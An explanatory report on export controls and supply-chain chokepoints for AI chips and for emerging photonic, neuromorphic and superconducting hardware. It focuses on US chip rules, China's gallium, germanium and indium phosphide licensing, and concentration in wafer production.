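# Supply-chain chokepoints in photonic, neuromorphic and superconducting computing

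## What makes an input a chokepoint, and what the new hardware is made of

Photonic, neuromorphic and superconducting computing are three kinds of hardware that differ from the standard digital chip. Photonic computers do part of a calculation with light, neuromorphic chips compute with units that behave roughly like nerve cells, and superconducting computers use circuits cooled until current flows through them without resistance. Much of the interest in them comes from the amount of electricity that artificial intelligence (AI) uses. None yet competes with the graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models.

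Governments can restrict who gets those GPUs. Since October 2022 the United States has required an export licence for the most capable AI chips bound for China. An export licence is case-by-case permission to ship a listed item abroad, and a government can refuse or delay it without declaring a ban. The usual legal basis is that the item is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A government can use such restrictions effectively only on a chokepoint, which is an input that few suppliers can provide and that users cannot soon replace. The new hardware needs some different inputs, including gallium, indium phosphide crystals and helium-3, and the governments that can restrict these are not always the ones that can restrict GPUs.

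### How the controls on AI chips work

Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on the same few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other organisations' designs. It prints the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon using very short-wavelength light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor that supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory.

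*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%. For contract manufacturing at the 10-nanometre generation and below, it gives TSMC about 90% in 2020 and Samsung the rest. These figures are old, but the paper's argument does not depend on their exact values. It argues that computing power is better suited to regulation than data or algorithms because it is detectable (a large cluster draws tens of megawatts), excludable (whoever holds a chip can keep others off it), quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain. Concentration strengthens the other properties because a regulator can more easily count the chips leaving a handful of factories.

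The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, has written rules for most of these stages. For the chips themselves, it sets performance thresholds. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800.

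The first version of the rule restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with one another, and Nvidia responded by selling China models with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended that workaround. It replaced link speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. A companion rule extended the controls on chipmaking tools, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese controls. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reasonably counts the new definition as a success because buyers moved from legal workarounds to smuggling. The bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*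 records.

Foundries then became checkpoints. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dealt with chips that foundries make for customers who may be fronts for others. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. According to a later notice from the bureau (2026), they could overcome this presumption in three ways, involving approved designers, approved packagers or designers who met set criteria. The bureau narrowed these options in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered in Israel, for example, now need individual approval. Such a rule would probably not work in an industry with two hundred capable foundries.

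The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also covers the use of chips as well as their sale. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Holland & Knight give the threshold as 12 million TPP. That is roughly 760 H100s at the score above. TechCrunch estimated about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

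The US has also loosened some export controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved license applications for certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the volume that goes to American customers.

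Political scientists describe this kind of power more generally as "weaponized interdependence", which *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The idea comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019), which argues that global networks tend to grow a few heavily connected hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it to watch what others do (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). To do this, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions, and where several states share the hubs, they may have to act together. In the paper's cases, the United States and its allies could cut banks out of SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments,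 whereas on the internet Washington had the legal means to collect information but not to exclude other states.

Farrell and Newman's account may apply only partly to crystals and gases. They exclude commodities that have many suppliers and don't need network infrastructure, and they treat dependence on another country for a single good as an older, separate source of power. A foundry or a supplier of design software resembles one of their hubs, but a refined metal is closer to the older kind of dependence, where the questions are who else can produce the good and how soon.

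### Six tests of a usable chokepoint

A concentrated market is easy to find and often useless to a government. Six tests help to tell the difference.

1. Concentration: how few suppliers, and how few countries, provide the input?
2. Time to replace: how long would users need to find another supplier or design the input out?
3. Amount needed per unit of computing: how much of the input does a given quantity of calculation take?
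4. Visibility: can a government observe shipments of the input and its eventual use?
5. Legal reach: do the government's laws cover the supplier, the item and the buyer?
6. Cost: what would the government using the control lose, including through retaliation?

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers, with shares in per cent:

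$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. American competition authorities treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated in their 2023 merger guidelines. The shares that Sastry and colleagues give for advanced contract manufacturing in 2020, 90% and 10%, yield 8,200. The result depends on how the market is defined. TSMC and Samsung together held 74.3% of the market for all generations of chip combined, so a definition that includes car chips along with AI chips would make the chokepoint look much weaker. An index by company can also hide concentration by country, which matters to anyone studying governments. If the four equal firms were all in one country, the index would still be 2,500 by company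 but 10,000 by country.

How long an input takes to replace usually matters more than its suppliers' market shares. ASML's position has lasted because EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues also cite analysts who think manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV, but much less efficiently. A poor substitute may be good enough for a state that cares little about price. Control over an input also gives those it is used against a reason to look for a substitute. Farrell and Newman recount that before the First World War, Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables and Germany tried to bypass them by developing wireless.

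Needing only a small amount of an input can weaken or strengthen a chokepoint. If a processor requires one gram of some material, a one-tonne stockpile is enough for a million processors, and a smuggler can carry a meaningful quantity in a suitcase. But when an input makes up a tiny share of the final cost, buyers have little reason to look for alternatives until supply stops. Large machines that need regular service are difficult to stockpile or hide. Sastry and colleagues mention reports that China stockpiled chipmaking equipment and materials ahead of expected controls.

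Although GPUs are about as traceable as goods get, visibility has been the weak point of the controls on them. The licensing authority could see the shipments but could not easily see who used the chips afterwards. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of AI-chip importers as the controls on China tightened. Companies there could rent computing time to Chinese customers, apparently within the law as the bureau then enforced it. Under the November 2026 rule, according to Holland & Knight, an exporter is treated as knowing of a prohibited use if its data-centre customer will not say enough about its own clients. Nobody could run that kind of check on a kilogram of refined metal once a factory has used it in a thousand wafers.

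The same episode shows the limits of legal reach. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, since the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The bureau had also backed a bill to widen its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one, but it now claims the authority without the bill. That claim may hold up, but a government that has to stretch its statute is in a weaker position than one that can stop shipments at its own ports.

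Finally, whether a government uses a chokepoint depends on how much doing so would hurt its own country. Exporters lose sales, and the other side can look for chokepoints of its own. China answered the American chip controls with export restrictions on raw materials for chipmaking, as Sastry and colleagues noted in early 2024. They also report a dispute, which the evidence does not settle, over whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency or China was heading there anyway. If a control works for three years but creates a rival supplier in the fourth, the first year's trade figures will not show that damage.

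### Factory, owner and know-how

Who controls an input can depend on whether control means hosting the factory, owning it, or knowing how to run the process. For instance, the American company AXT grows its indium phosphide crystals in Beijing.

American chip rules can apply because of place, ownership or technology. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries for which advanced GPUs already needed a licence before the November rule added five more. Licence requirements based on ownership apply to a company with a Chinese parent wherever it operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

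These forms of control work at different speeds. The government of the country where the factory stands can halt shipments within days, whatever the owner wants. The owner's government can put pressure on the parent company but may be unable to get any wafers out of the factory's country. Know-how matters little in the first weeks of a cut-off but a great deal over several years, because the people who have it can rebuild the plant elsewhere. Ownership is also hard to police. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year, until 9 November 2026, a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates.

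### How the new machines compute

Little research on governing AI hardware covers these machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical controls that could be built around chips, excludes neuromorphic, quantum and optical hardware, and describes the governance of quantum and optical hardware as less explored. The analysis therefore has to start with what each machine does and what goes into it.

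Photonic computing uses light in a chip to do part of a calculation, usually matrix multiplication. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying a list of inputs by stored weights and adding up the products, $y_i = \sum_j w_{ij} x_j$. In one common design, modulators set the brightness of several beams of slightly different colours, one for each input $x_j$. An adjustable element then lets through a fraction of each beam, which represents the weight $w_{ij}$. A photodetector collects all the beams at once, and its current gives the sum. The multiplication and addition happen while the light crosses the chip, which developers hope will save time and energy. Memory and most other operations stay electronic, and converting between digital numbers and analogue light reduces the savings. Noise also limits precision. The main parts are lasers, a chip of silicon or lithium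 niobate that guides and modulates the light, photodetectors and supporting electronics. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described in *Nature* a photonic processor that ran standard image and language models at close to ordinary digital accuracy, and the German company Q.ANT has installed a system at a supercomputing centre near Munich. The technology is at the stage of demonstrations and first products, and no publicly known frontier model has been trained on it.

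Optical interconnect, which is often confused with photonic computing, moves data between electronic chips by light and does no calculation. AI data centres already use it in huge quantities, mostly through optical transceivers, modules that turn electrical signals into light and back at the ends of a fibre. The two technologies draw on many of the same lasers, wafers, detectors and foundries, and nearly all the evidence on supply comes from interconnect because that is where the customers are. This evidence shows who makes a laser and what happens when the material for it runs short, but it is a poor guide to how much a photonic computer would need, since the number of lasers and modulators per unit of calculation depends on designs that have not settled. A restriction on these parts today would affect conventional GPU clusters first.

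Neuromorphic chips compute with networks of spiking, neuron-like units and keep memory close to those units. Each unit adds up the pulses it receives, weighted by the strength of each connection, and this total slowly leaks away. When the total crosses a threshold, the unit sends out a pulse and resets. Units that receive no pulses do almost no work, so the chip can save energy when its input is sparse, as with a microphone in a quiet room. It saves much less on the dense arithmetic of a large language model. Spiking networks are also harder to train than ordinary ones, because a spike is all-or-nothing and the standard training method relies on small, smooth adjustments. Most neuromorphic chips are ordinary silicon from ordinary foundries, although some designs store the connection strengths in special memory materials. The largest system Intel has announced, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips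 and 1.15 billion artificial neurons and went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. Commercial products are far smaller and mostly process signals from sensors.

Superconducting digital computers replace the transistor with the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. In single flux quantum (SFQ) logic, a junction that switches releases a voltage pulse lasting a few picoseconds. The area under the pulse is always $h/2e$, Planck's constant over twice the electron's charge, or about 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds. A pulse within a clock period represents 1 and its absence represents 0. The circuits use very little energy to switch and can run at tens of gigahertz, but they need about 4 kelvin, so every system includes a cryocooler (a closed-cycle machine that reuses its helium) or a larger refrigeration plant. The other essential parts are niobium circuits from a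 specialist foundry, wiring between cold and warm electronics, and memory, which is still the hardest to supply in any quantity at that temperature. Superconducting computing is the least mature of the three families. A 2021 research processor from Yokohama National University, built in a related low-energy logic, handled 4-bit numbers with a little over 20,000 junctions, compared with 80 billion transistors in an H100.

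Superconducting quantum computers also use Josephson junctions, but as qubits, which hold quantum states instead of ordinary bits. They operate at about 10 millikelvin, which requires a dilution refrigerator, a machine that cools by mixing helium-3 with helium-4. They cannot replace GPUs for training neural networks, but their developers compete with SFQ developers for some of the same specialist fabrication and cooling equipment. Quantum laboratories currently buy far more of the coldest refrigerators than SFQ developers do.

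## Gallium and germanium: China's export licences since 2023

Gallium and germanium are minor metals that refiners recover in small amounts as by-products. Gallium comes mostly from bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and germanium from certain zinc ores and some brown coal. Photonic chips and optical links contain both, usually as compounds or very thin layers. China refines almost all of the world's new gallium and probably about two-thirds of its germanium. Since August 2023, exporters in China have needed a government licence to send either metal abroad.

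### From licences to a ban and back

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced the licence requirement on 3 July 2023, nine months after the United States first restricted AI chips. MOFCOM's *关于对镓、锗相关物项实施出口管制的公告* (2023), issued jointly with the customs administration, took effect on 1 August. It named no country, so for sixteen months the same rules applied to American and German buyers.

China tightened its controls on exports to the United States on 3 December 2024, one day after Washington announced new restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, mentions both events. MOFCOM's *关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告* (2024) banned exports of all dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. For other American buyers, the ministry would "in principle"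 refuse licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, a wording that left officials room for exceptions. Anyone in any country who transferred Chinese-origin items to American buyers in violation of these rules would also be liable under Chinese law.

The Chinese authorities had repealed the 2023 notice and ten others two days earlier, on 1 December 2024, as CISTEC's *2024年12月1日より廃止の公告* (2024), a Japanese translation of the list, records. Exports of gallium and germanium still required a licence under new general regulations for dual-use items.

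After Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea, MOFCOM suspended the refusals for American civilian buyers from 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026. MOFCOM's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) leaves the military ban in place. On 24 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, past the truce's expiry on 10 January.

The extension leaves the general licensing requirements and the military ban in place, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, overstated the change by calling it a suspension of export controls on the metals. An American company can apply for Chinese germanium to make civilian lenses but is not entitled to it, and it cannot legally buy any for a defence contract.

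| Period | Civilian buyers in the US | US military users | Civilian buyers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 to 2 December 2024 | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| 3 December 2024 to 8 November 2025 | Refusal "in principle" | Ban | Licence |
| 9 November 2025 to 27 January 2027 | Licence | Ban | Licence |

### How a Chinese dual-use licence works

The exporter applies to MOFCOM through the provincial commerce department. Under the 2023 notice, the application had to include the contract, a technical description or test report, identity documents for the company's managers, information about the importer, and a certificate stating the end user and end use. MOFCOM reviews the application, alone or with other ministries, within a legal time limit. It must send cases with a major effect on national security to the State Council, China's cabinet. Customs officers release the goods only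 if the exporter presents the licence.

The system also makes it harder to build stockpiles abroad, because the exporter has to name a final user and a trader who is storing metal in case of trouble doesn't have one. The US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2025) gives this requirement as the reason why rebuilding depleted stocks outside China was difficult in 2024.

Chinese officials learn from the paperwork who is buying and why, at least for the first sale. If a foreign buyer breaks the conditions, MOFCOM can put that buyer on a control list and stop sales to it, as Mondaq's *China releases latest export control measures on gallium and germanium* explains.

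Officials can also delay exports. In August 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that Taiwanese optics companies had faced long customs checks on germanium and quartz materials from China since 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* interprets the delays as selective pressure on Taiwan's optical and chip industries, but notes that all of Nikkei's sources were Taiwanese. According to Sachwert Magazin's *China bremst kritische Rohstoffe nach Taiwan aus*, Taiwan's economics ministry said that China had introduced no new export control and that the effects were manageable in the short term. The evidence for deliberate pressure is suggestive at best, but the licensing system would allow it, because officials can slow a review without announcing it and the buyer can't easily prove that the delay is a punishment.

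### Where the two elements enter optical hardware

MOFCOM's 2023 list has eight gallium items: the metal, gallium nitride, gallium oxide, gallium phosphide, gallium arsenide, indium gallium arsenide, gallium selenide and gallium antimonide. The six germanium items are the metal, zone-refined ingots, zinc germanium phosphide, substrates for growing crystal layers, germanium dioxide and germanium tetrachloride. For optics, gallium arsenide and germanium tetrachloride matter more than the raw metals.

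Gallium arsenide emits light efficiently, unlike silicon, and manufacturers use it to make many of the lasers for short data-centre links. China's control list covers it at every stage from crystal to wafers with device layers. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, the Geological Survey's latest summary, says that indium phosphide can replace it in infrared lasers at some wavelengths. But Chinese exporters need licences for indium phosphide too, so switching materials does not avoid the export controls.

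Germanium is most important in photodetectors. Optical links mostly use light at wavelengths of about 1.3 or 1.55 micrometres. Silicon is transparent to this light, so a silicon chip can guide it but can hardly detect it. Germanium absorbs the light and produces a current. Foundries that offer such detectors grow small patches of germanium directly on the silicon. Some photonic computers add up their weighted inputs in these detectors.

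These patches are usually made from germane, a gas made of germanium and hydrogen. MOFCOM's 2023 list names germanium metal and germanium dioxide, from which gas companies can make germane, but not germane itself. Many of the fast driver chips that supply electrical signals to modulators also contain germanium, in a thin layer of silicon-germanium alloy in their transistors.

Manufacturers add germanium to the core of an optical fibre to raise its refractive index above that of the surrounding glass, which keeps light in the core. They add it as germanium tetrachloride vapour while making the preform, the glass rod from which they draw the fibre. *稀有“味精” 供需错配加剧，锗价半年涨逾八成* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, quoted a large preform maker as saying that germanium was a very small share of its material costs but hard to replace. Fibre is the largest American use of germanium,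 ahead of infrared optics, according to Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026).

### How much a wafer needs

Suppose a foundry covers an entire 300 mm wafer with germanium 1 micrometre thick. The wafer's area is about 707 square centimetres and germanium's density is 5.32 grams per cubic centimetre, so the film weighs

$$m = 707\ \text{cm}^2 \times 0.0001\ \text{cm} \times 5.32\ \text{g/cm}^3 \approx 0.38\ \text{g}$$

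Finished chips contain much less, because detectors take up only a small part of the surface. But the foundry has to buy more germanium than it deposits, because some of the germane passes through the machine without leaving any on the wafer. Even if nine-tenths of the germanium were wasted, a million fully coated wafers would take only 3.8 tonnes. That is about 1% of world demand in 2025, which S&P Global put at 343 tonnes, according to *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026), a Reuters report on Kitco.

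A foundry making 100,000 such wafers a year would need 380 kg, or about 70 litres of solid metal, assuming the same waste. The foundry could also afford the metal at a much higher price. At $14,000 a kilogram, ten times the 2023 average, the film on one wafer would contain about $5 of metal, while processing the wafer costs thousands of dollars.

A germanium ban is therefore a poor way to stop anyone from making photonic chips. Foundries could store years of supply, outbid almost every other user or buy recycled metal. But they need very pure germane gas from suppliers they have already tested, and a supplier that runs out of feedstock could interrupt production for weeks or months, even while plenty of metal is available elsewhere.

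Infrared optics would suffer much sooner. A flat germanium blank for a thermal-camera lens, 50 mm across and 5 mm thick, weighs about 52 g, as much as the films on nearly 140 wafers. This fits what has happened since 2023. An analyst at the price-reporting company Argus told Reuters that makers of infrared optics had particularly struggled with tight supply.

Gallium arsenide takes more material because it forms the whole wafer, most of which only supports the thin layers that emit light. A typical 150 mm wafer, about 0.675 mm thick, contains roughly 31 g of gallium, about 80 times the weight of the germanium film. But a manufacturer can cut many thousands of small lasers from one wafer, so stockpiling gallium would still be practical for a laser maker, though the maker would also need someone outside China to turn the metal into good crystals.

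### Who produces the metals, and where they go

Schnebele estimates that China produced 900 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025, 99% of the world total, and that Japan and Russia produced the other 9 tonnes. Treating each country as a single supplier gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 9,800, close to the 10,000 of a monopoly. For germanium, Tolcin calls China the leading producer but gives no share, because few producers publish their output. The consultancy Project Blue told Reuters that China's share was 68.6% in 2025.

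The licences required for all germanium exports seem to have reduced the trade at least as much as China's ban on exports to the United States did. According to Tolcin, China's exports of germanium metal in the first nine months of the year fell from 36,656 kg in 2023 to 18,787 kg in 2024 and 7,520 kg in 2025. Exports had therefore fallen by nearly half before the ban began. Some of that drop may reflect buyers stocking up in 2023 before the licences took effect, and China's own demand was also growing. But the ban covered only the United States, and China's total exports in the first nine months of 2025 were 79% below those in the same period of 2023.

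The ban affected American purchases of the two metals differently. US imports of germanium metal fell by 67% in 2025, to an estimated 7,000 kg. Imports of germanium dioxide rose by 55%, which Tolcin attributes to companies buying ahead of possible tariffs on Canada. The total germanium content of the two fell by a quarter. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled to 25,000 kg, although the ban was in force for ten months of the year.

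Those 25 tonnes are nearly three times the 9 tonnes of primary gallium that the rest of the world produced. At least 16 tonnes must therefore have come from recycling, old stocks or China, directly or through other countries. Canada and Germany, which produce no primary gallium, were among the main sellers of gallium metal to the United States in 2021–24. They can refine or recycle gallium, but much of what they sell was probably first produced in China.

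Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US*, relaying Reuters, confirms that the ban led some American companies to redirect shipments through third countries. Chinese law forbade this for Chinese-origin metal, but the rule is hard to enforce because Chinese officials would have to trace the metal through foreign refineries that may have mixed it with scrap. The import figures show that China's law covered more gallium than China could control in practice, though not how much metal came through third countries.

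Both metals became more expensive despite the rerouting. The average European price of germanium metal rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025. Gallium in China rose from $240 in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double* puts it at about $2,100 in early March 2026, four months after China had suspended the ban. By September 2026, prices of the two metals were nine to ten times their 2023 levels, according to Reuters.

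Export controls explain only part of the rise in germanium prices. The price inside China rose by more than 83% in the first half of 2026, which 每日经济新闻 links to demand for fibre, much of it for AI data centres. Limits on exports should, if anything, keep domestic prices down. The effect of the controls shows more clearly in the gap between Chinese and foreign prices. SMM's *Supply-demand pattern unchanged, germanium prices continue to consolidate on a strong note*, a market review from October 2026, reports that germanium has long cost much more outside China than inside it. If exports were unrestricted, traders would buy in China and sell abroad until the gap closed.

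China gives up little revenue by withholding the metals. American companies imported about $15 million of gallium metal and $66 million of germanium metal and dioxide from all countries in 2025. China's gain is harder to measure. Bloomberg's *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, published in The Straits Times, credits Chinese export controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, but those controls also covered rare earths, and nobody can tell how much gallium and germanium contributed.

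### New refining outside China

Neither metal is geologically scarce. Schnebele estimates that the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, and a mine in Alaska produces zinc ore containing germanium, some of which is refined in Canada. Countries other than China lack equipment to extract the metals, and refinery owners there do not expect to earn enough from doing so. A zinc or alumina refinery makes its money from the main product and will not expand just to sell a few more tonnes of a by-product.

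Several companies now plan to add this equipment. METLEN in Greece has begun pilot production and aims for 50 tonnes of gallium a year by 2028. Alcoa and Sojitz plan a gallium plant in Australia, and Korea Zinc plans to produce both metals in South Korea and Tennessee. S&P Global expects eight projects to raise gallium capacity outside China from about 5 tonnes to 386 tonnes by 2030. Reuters calculates that users outside China would still rely on China for 65% of their gallium, because demand is growing by about 12% a year. S&P expects germanium capacity outside China to meet about 48% of non-Chinese demand by 2030.

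These forecasts assume that the plants get built and stay open. China had the capacity to produce 1,600 tonnes of gallium in 2025 and used little more than half of it, so its producers could push prices down just as the new plants start selling. Jack Bedder, Project Blue's founder, thinks other countries can materially reduce their dependence within five years but considers ending it much less realistic. Piyush Goel of the consultancy CRU expects governments will probably have to guarantee minimum prices to keep the new producers in business.

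## Indium phosphide and the lasers made from it

Silicon can guide, split and modulate light but produces it very poorly. The light in a photonic chip or a long data-centre link therefore comes from a separate laser, which manufacturers usually build on a wafer of indium phosphide (InP). China has required a licence to export InP since February 2025. American and Japanese companies make most of the advanced lasers, so different governments have power over the wafers and over the finished lasers.

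### Why silicon cannot be the laser

A semiconductor laser produces light when electrons drop across the band gap, a range of energies that no electron in the crystal can have. An electron that crosses the gap has to give up the difference in energy, and in a good laser material it usually does so by emitting a photon, a particle of light. The wavelength depends on the size of the gap:

$$\lambda\ (\text{micrometres}) \approx \frac{1.24}{E\ (\text{electronvolts})}$$

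An electron also has momentum, and a photon can carry away almost none of it. In InP, which has a "direct" band gap, the electron's momentum hardly changes in the drop, so it can emit a photon without help from the crystal. In silicon the momentum has to change a lot, and the electron can emit a photon only if a vibration of the crystal takes up the difference at the same moment. This rarely happens, and most electrons lose their energy as heat first.

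Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* gives InP's band gap as 1.34 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 0.93 micrometres. Most optical links use longer wavelengths, 1.3 or 1.55 micrometres, so pure InP is unsuitable as their light source. Manufacturers grow thin layers of related alloys on it, such as indium gallium arsenide phosphide, and adjust the alloy's composition to get the band gap they need.

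The atoms in these layers must line up with those in the wafer underneath, or the layers fill with defects that ruin the laser. The atomic spacing in gallium arsenide is nearly 4% smaller than in InP, so a factory cannot simply grow the same layers on gallium arsenide wafers.

### Indium is not the scarce part

Refiners recover indium as a by-product of zinc. Crangle (2026), in *Indium*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary, estimates that China refined 760 of the world's 1,100 tonnes in 2025, South Korea 180, Japan 65 and Canada 40. These figures give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 5,200 by country, far below gallium's 9,800. Refineries outside China used little more than half their capacity.

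Lasers need very little indium. A three-inch InP wafer 0.6 mm thick weighs about 13 g, of which about 10 g is indium worth roughly $4. *China's Indium Phosphide Surge* (Global Semi Research, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports market estimates of up to 1.5 million wafers a year. The estimates mix wafer sizes, but if all the wafers were three inches across, they would contain about 16 tonnes of indium. Even if crystal growers lost two-thirds of the material in cutting and polishing, they would need less than 50 tonnes a year, and countries other than China refine about 330. Most indium goes into the transparent coatings of flat screens, and laser companies can afford to pay far more for it than screen makers can.

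### What China controls

Sources disagree about whether China restricts exports of indium metal. Crangle includes indium among the minerals China placed under export restrictions in February 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* also says the metal came under control. Reuters' *China tightens indium metal's export scrutiny as AI demand increases*, from June 2026, says the metal was not on the list.

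The Chinese text supports Reuters. MOFCOM's Notice No. 10 of 2025, which took effect on publication on 4 February, has four indium entries: indium phosphide, trimethylindium, triethylindium, and the technology for producing them. The notice does list pure tellurium and bismuth metal, so its drafters probably left indium metal out on purpose.

Exports of unwrought indium were nevertheless 72% lower in September 2025 than a year earlier, according to figures cited by Crangle. The metal did not require an export licence, so licensing cannot explain the fall, and comparing two single months may exaggerate it. In 2026 a European buyer told Reuters that Chinese customs had asked for details of end users for the first time. Reuters also reported that a North American buyer's approvals were taking several days instead of coming the same day, but it found no blocked shipments. Some buyers fear that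 China is preparing to add the metal to its export control list. The US Defense Logistics Agency has asked suppliers for offers, seeking to stockpile up to 403 tons over three years.

Laser makers also need trimethylindium, a compound that evaporates easily. Factories use its vapour to deliver indium to the wafer when they grow the active layers. A laser maker that buys all its wafers in Japan could still depend on a Chinese licence for its trimethylindium. Chemical companies outside China also make the compound from indium metal, which would make a cut-off easier to survive.

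The 2025 notice has stayed in force despite the trade truce. Pillsbury, an American law firm, listed it as still valid in November 2025, when China had suspended several other controls. According to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026), the extended suspension announced in November 2026 covers gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials and graphite. China never had a separate rule against American civilian buyers of InP, so it had none to suspend. Exporters need a licence for every destination. China's ban on dual-use exports to the American military also applies, and could affect the InP chips in some radar receivers.

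### Who grows the crystals

To make a wafer, a manufacturer combines very pure indium and phosphorus, melts the compound at about 1,060°C and cools it slowly so that it solidifies as a single crystal. The furnace has to hold the melt under high pressure, because the phosphorus would otherwise escape as vapour. The manufacturer then saws the crystal into wafers and polishes them. Global Semi Research says Chinese companies can easily buy the furnaces and that the real barrier is controlling the process while the crystal grows.

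Few companies do this well. Creamer Media's *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, a Reuters report from June 2026, says that AXT of California and Sumitomo Electric of Japan together make almost 80% of the world's InP substrates. JX Advanced Metals, also Japanese, makes about 10%. If the first two companies' combined share is 80%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is lowest when they split it equally, so

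$$H \geq 40^2 + 40^2 + 10^2 = 3{,}300$$

This is well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Global Semi Research's estimates of 42% for Sumitomo, 36% for AXT and 13% for JX give nearly the same result, about 3,200 before counting smaller producers.

On those estimates, Japanese companies hold 55% of the market. Whether AXT counts as American or Chinese does not change the index by company, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to know who can stop a third of the world's supply.

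### An American company with factories in China

AXT is based in Fremont, California, and is listed on Nasdaq. The company said in January 2026 that it has factories at three sites in China and partly owns ten Chinese companies that produce raw materials.

After the licence requirement took effect, AXT could not ship InP out of China for nearly five months, until its Beijing subsidiary received its first permits in late June 2025. Its InP revenue more than tripled in the following quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, however, its total revenue was $23 million, below its forecast of $27–30 million, mainly because MOFCOM issued fewer permits than AXT had hoped, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026).

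Two later Semiconductor Today reports give AXT's InP revenue for most quarters: *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* and *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*.

| Quarter | AXT's InP revenue |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $3.6 million |
| July to September 2025 | $13.1 million |
| January to March 2026 | $13.6 million |
| April to June 2026 | $30.7 million |
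| July to September 2026 | $54.3 million |

AXT needs no permit to sell wafers inside China. By the second quarter of 2026, Chinese customers provided more than half of its revenue, partly because sales to Chinese laser makers were growing fast. One AXT executive expects Chinese and foreign customers each to account for 40–60% of sales in future. But when wafers are scarce, a rule that delays only exports gives Chinese laser makers an advantage, whether or not MOFCOM intended it.

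American ownership has not helped Washington much. In April 2026 AXT raised about $632 million by selling new shares, largely to expand its InP production in Beijing. American investors were helping to pay for factories whose exports China can stop. Moving production to California would also be difficult, because the Chinese notice covers process specifications and operating parameters as well as wafers. AXT would probably need a Chinese licence to transfer that information from its subsidiary to the United States.

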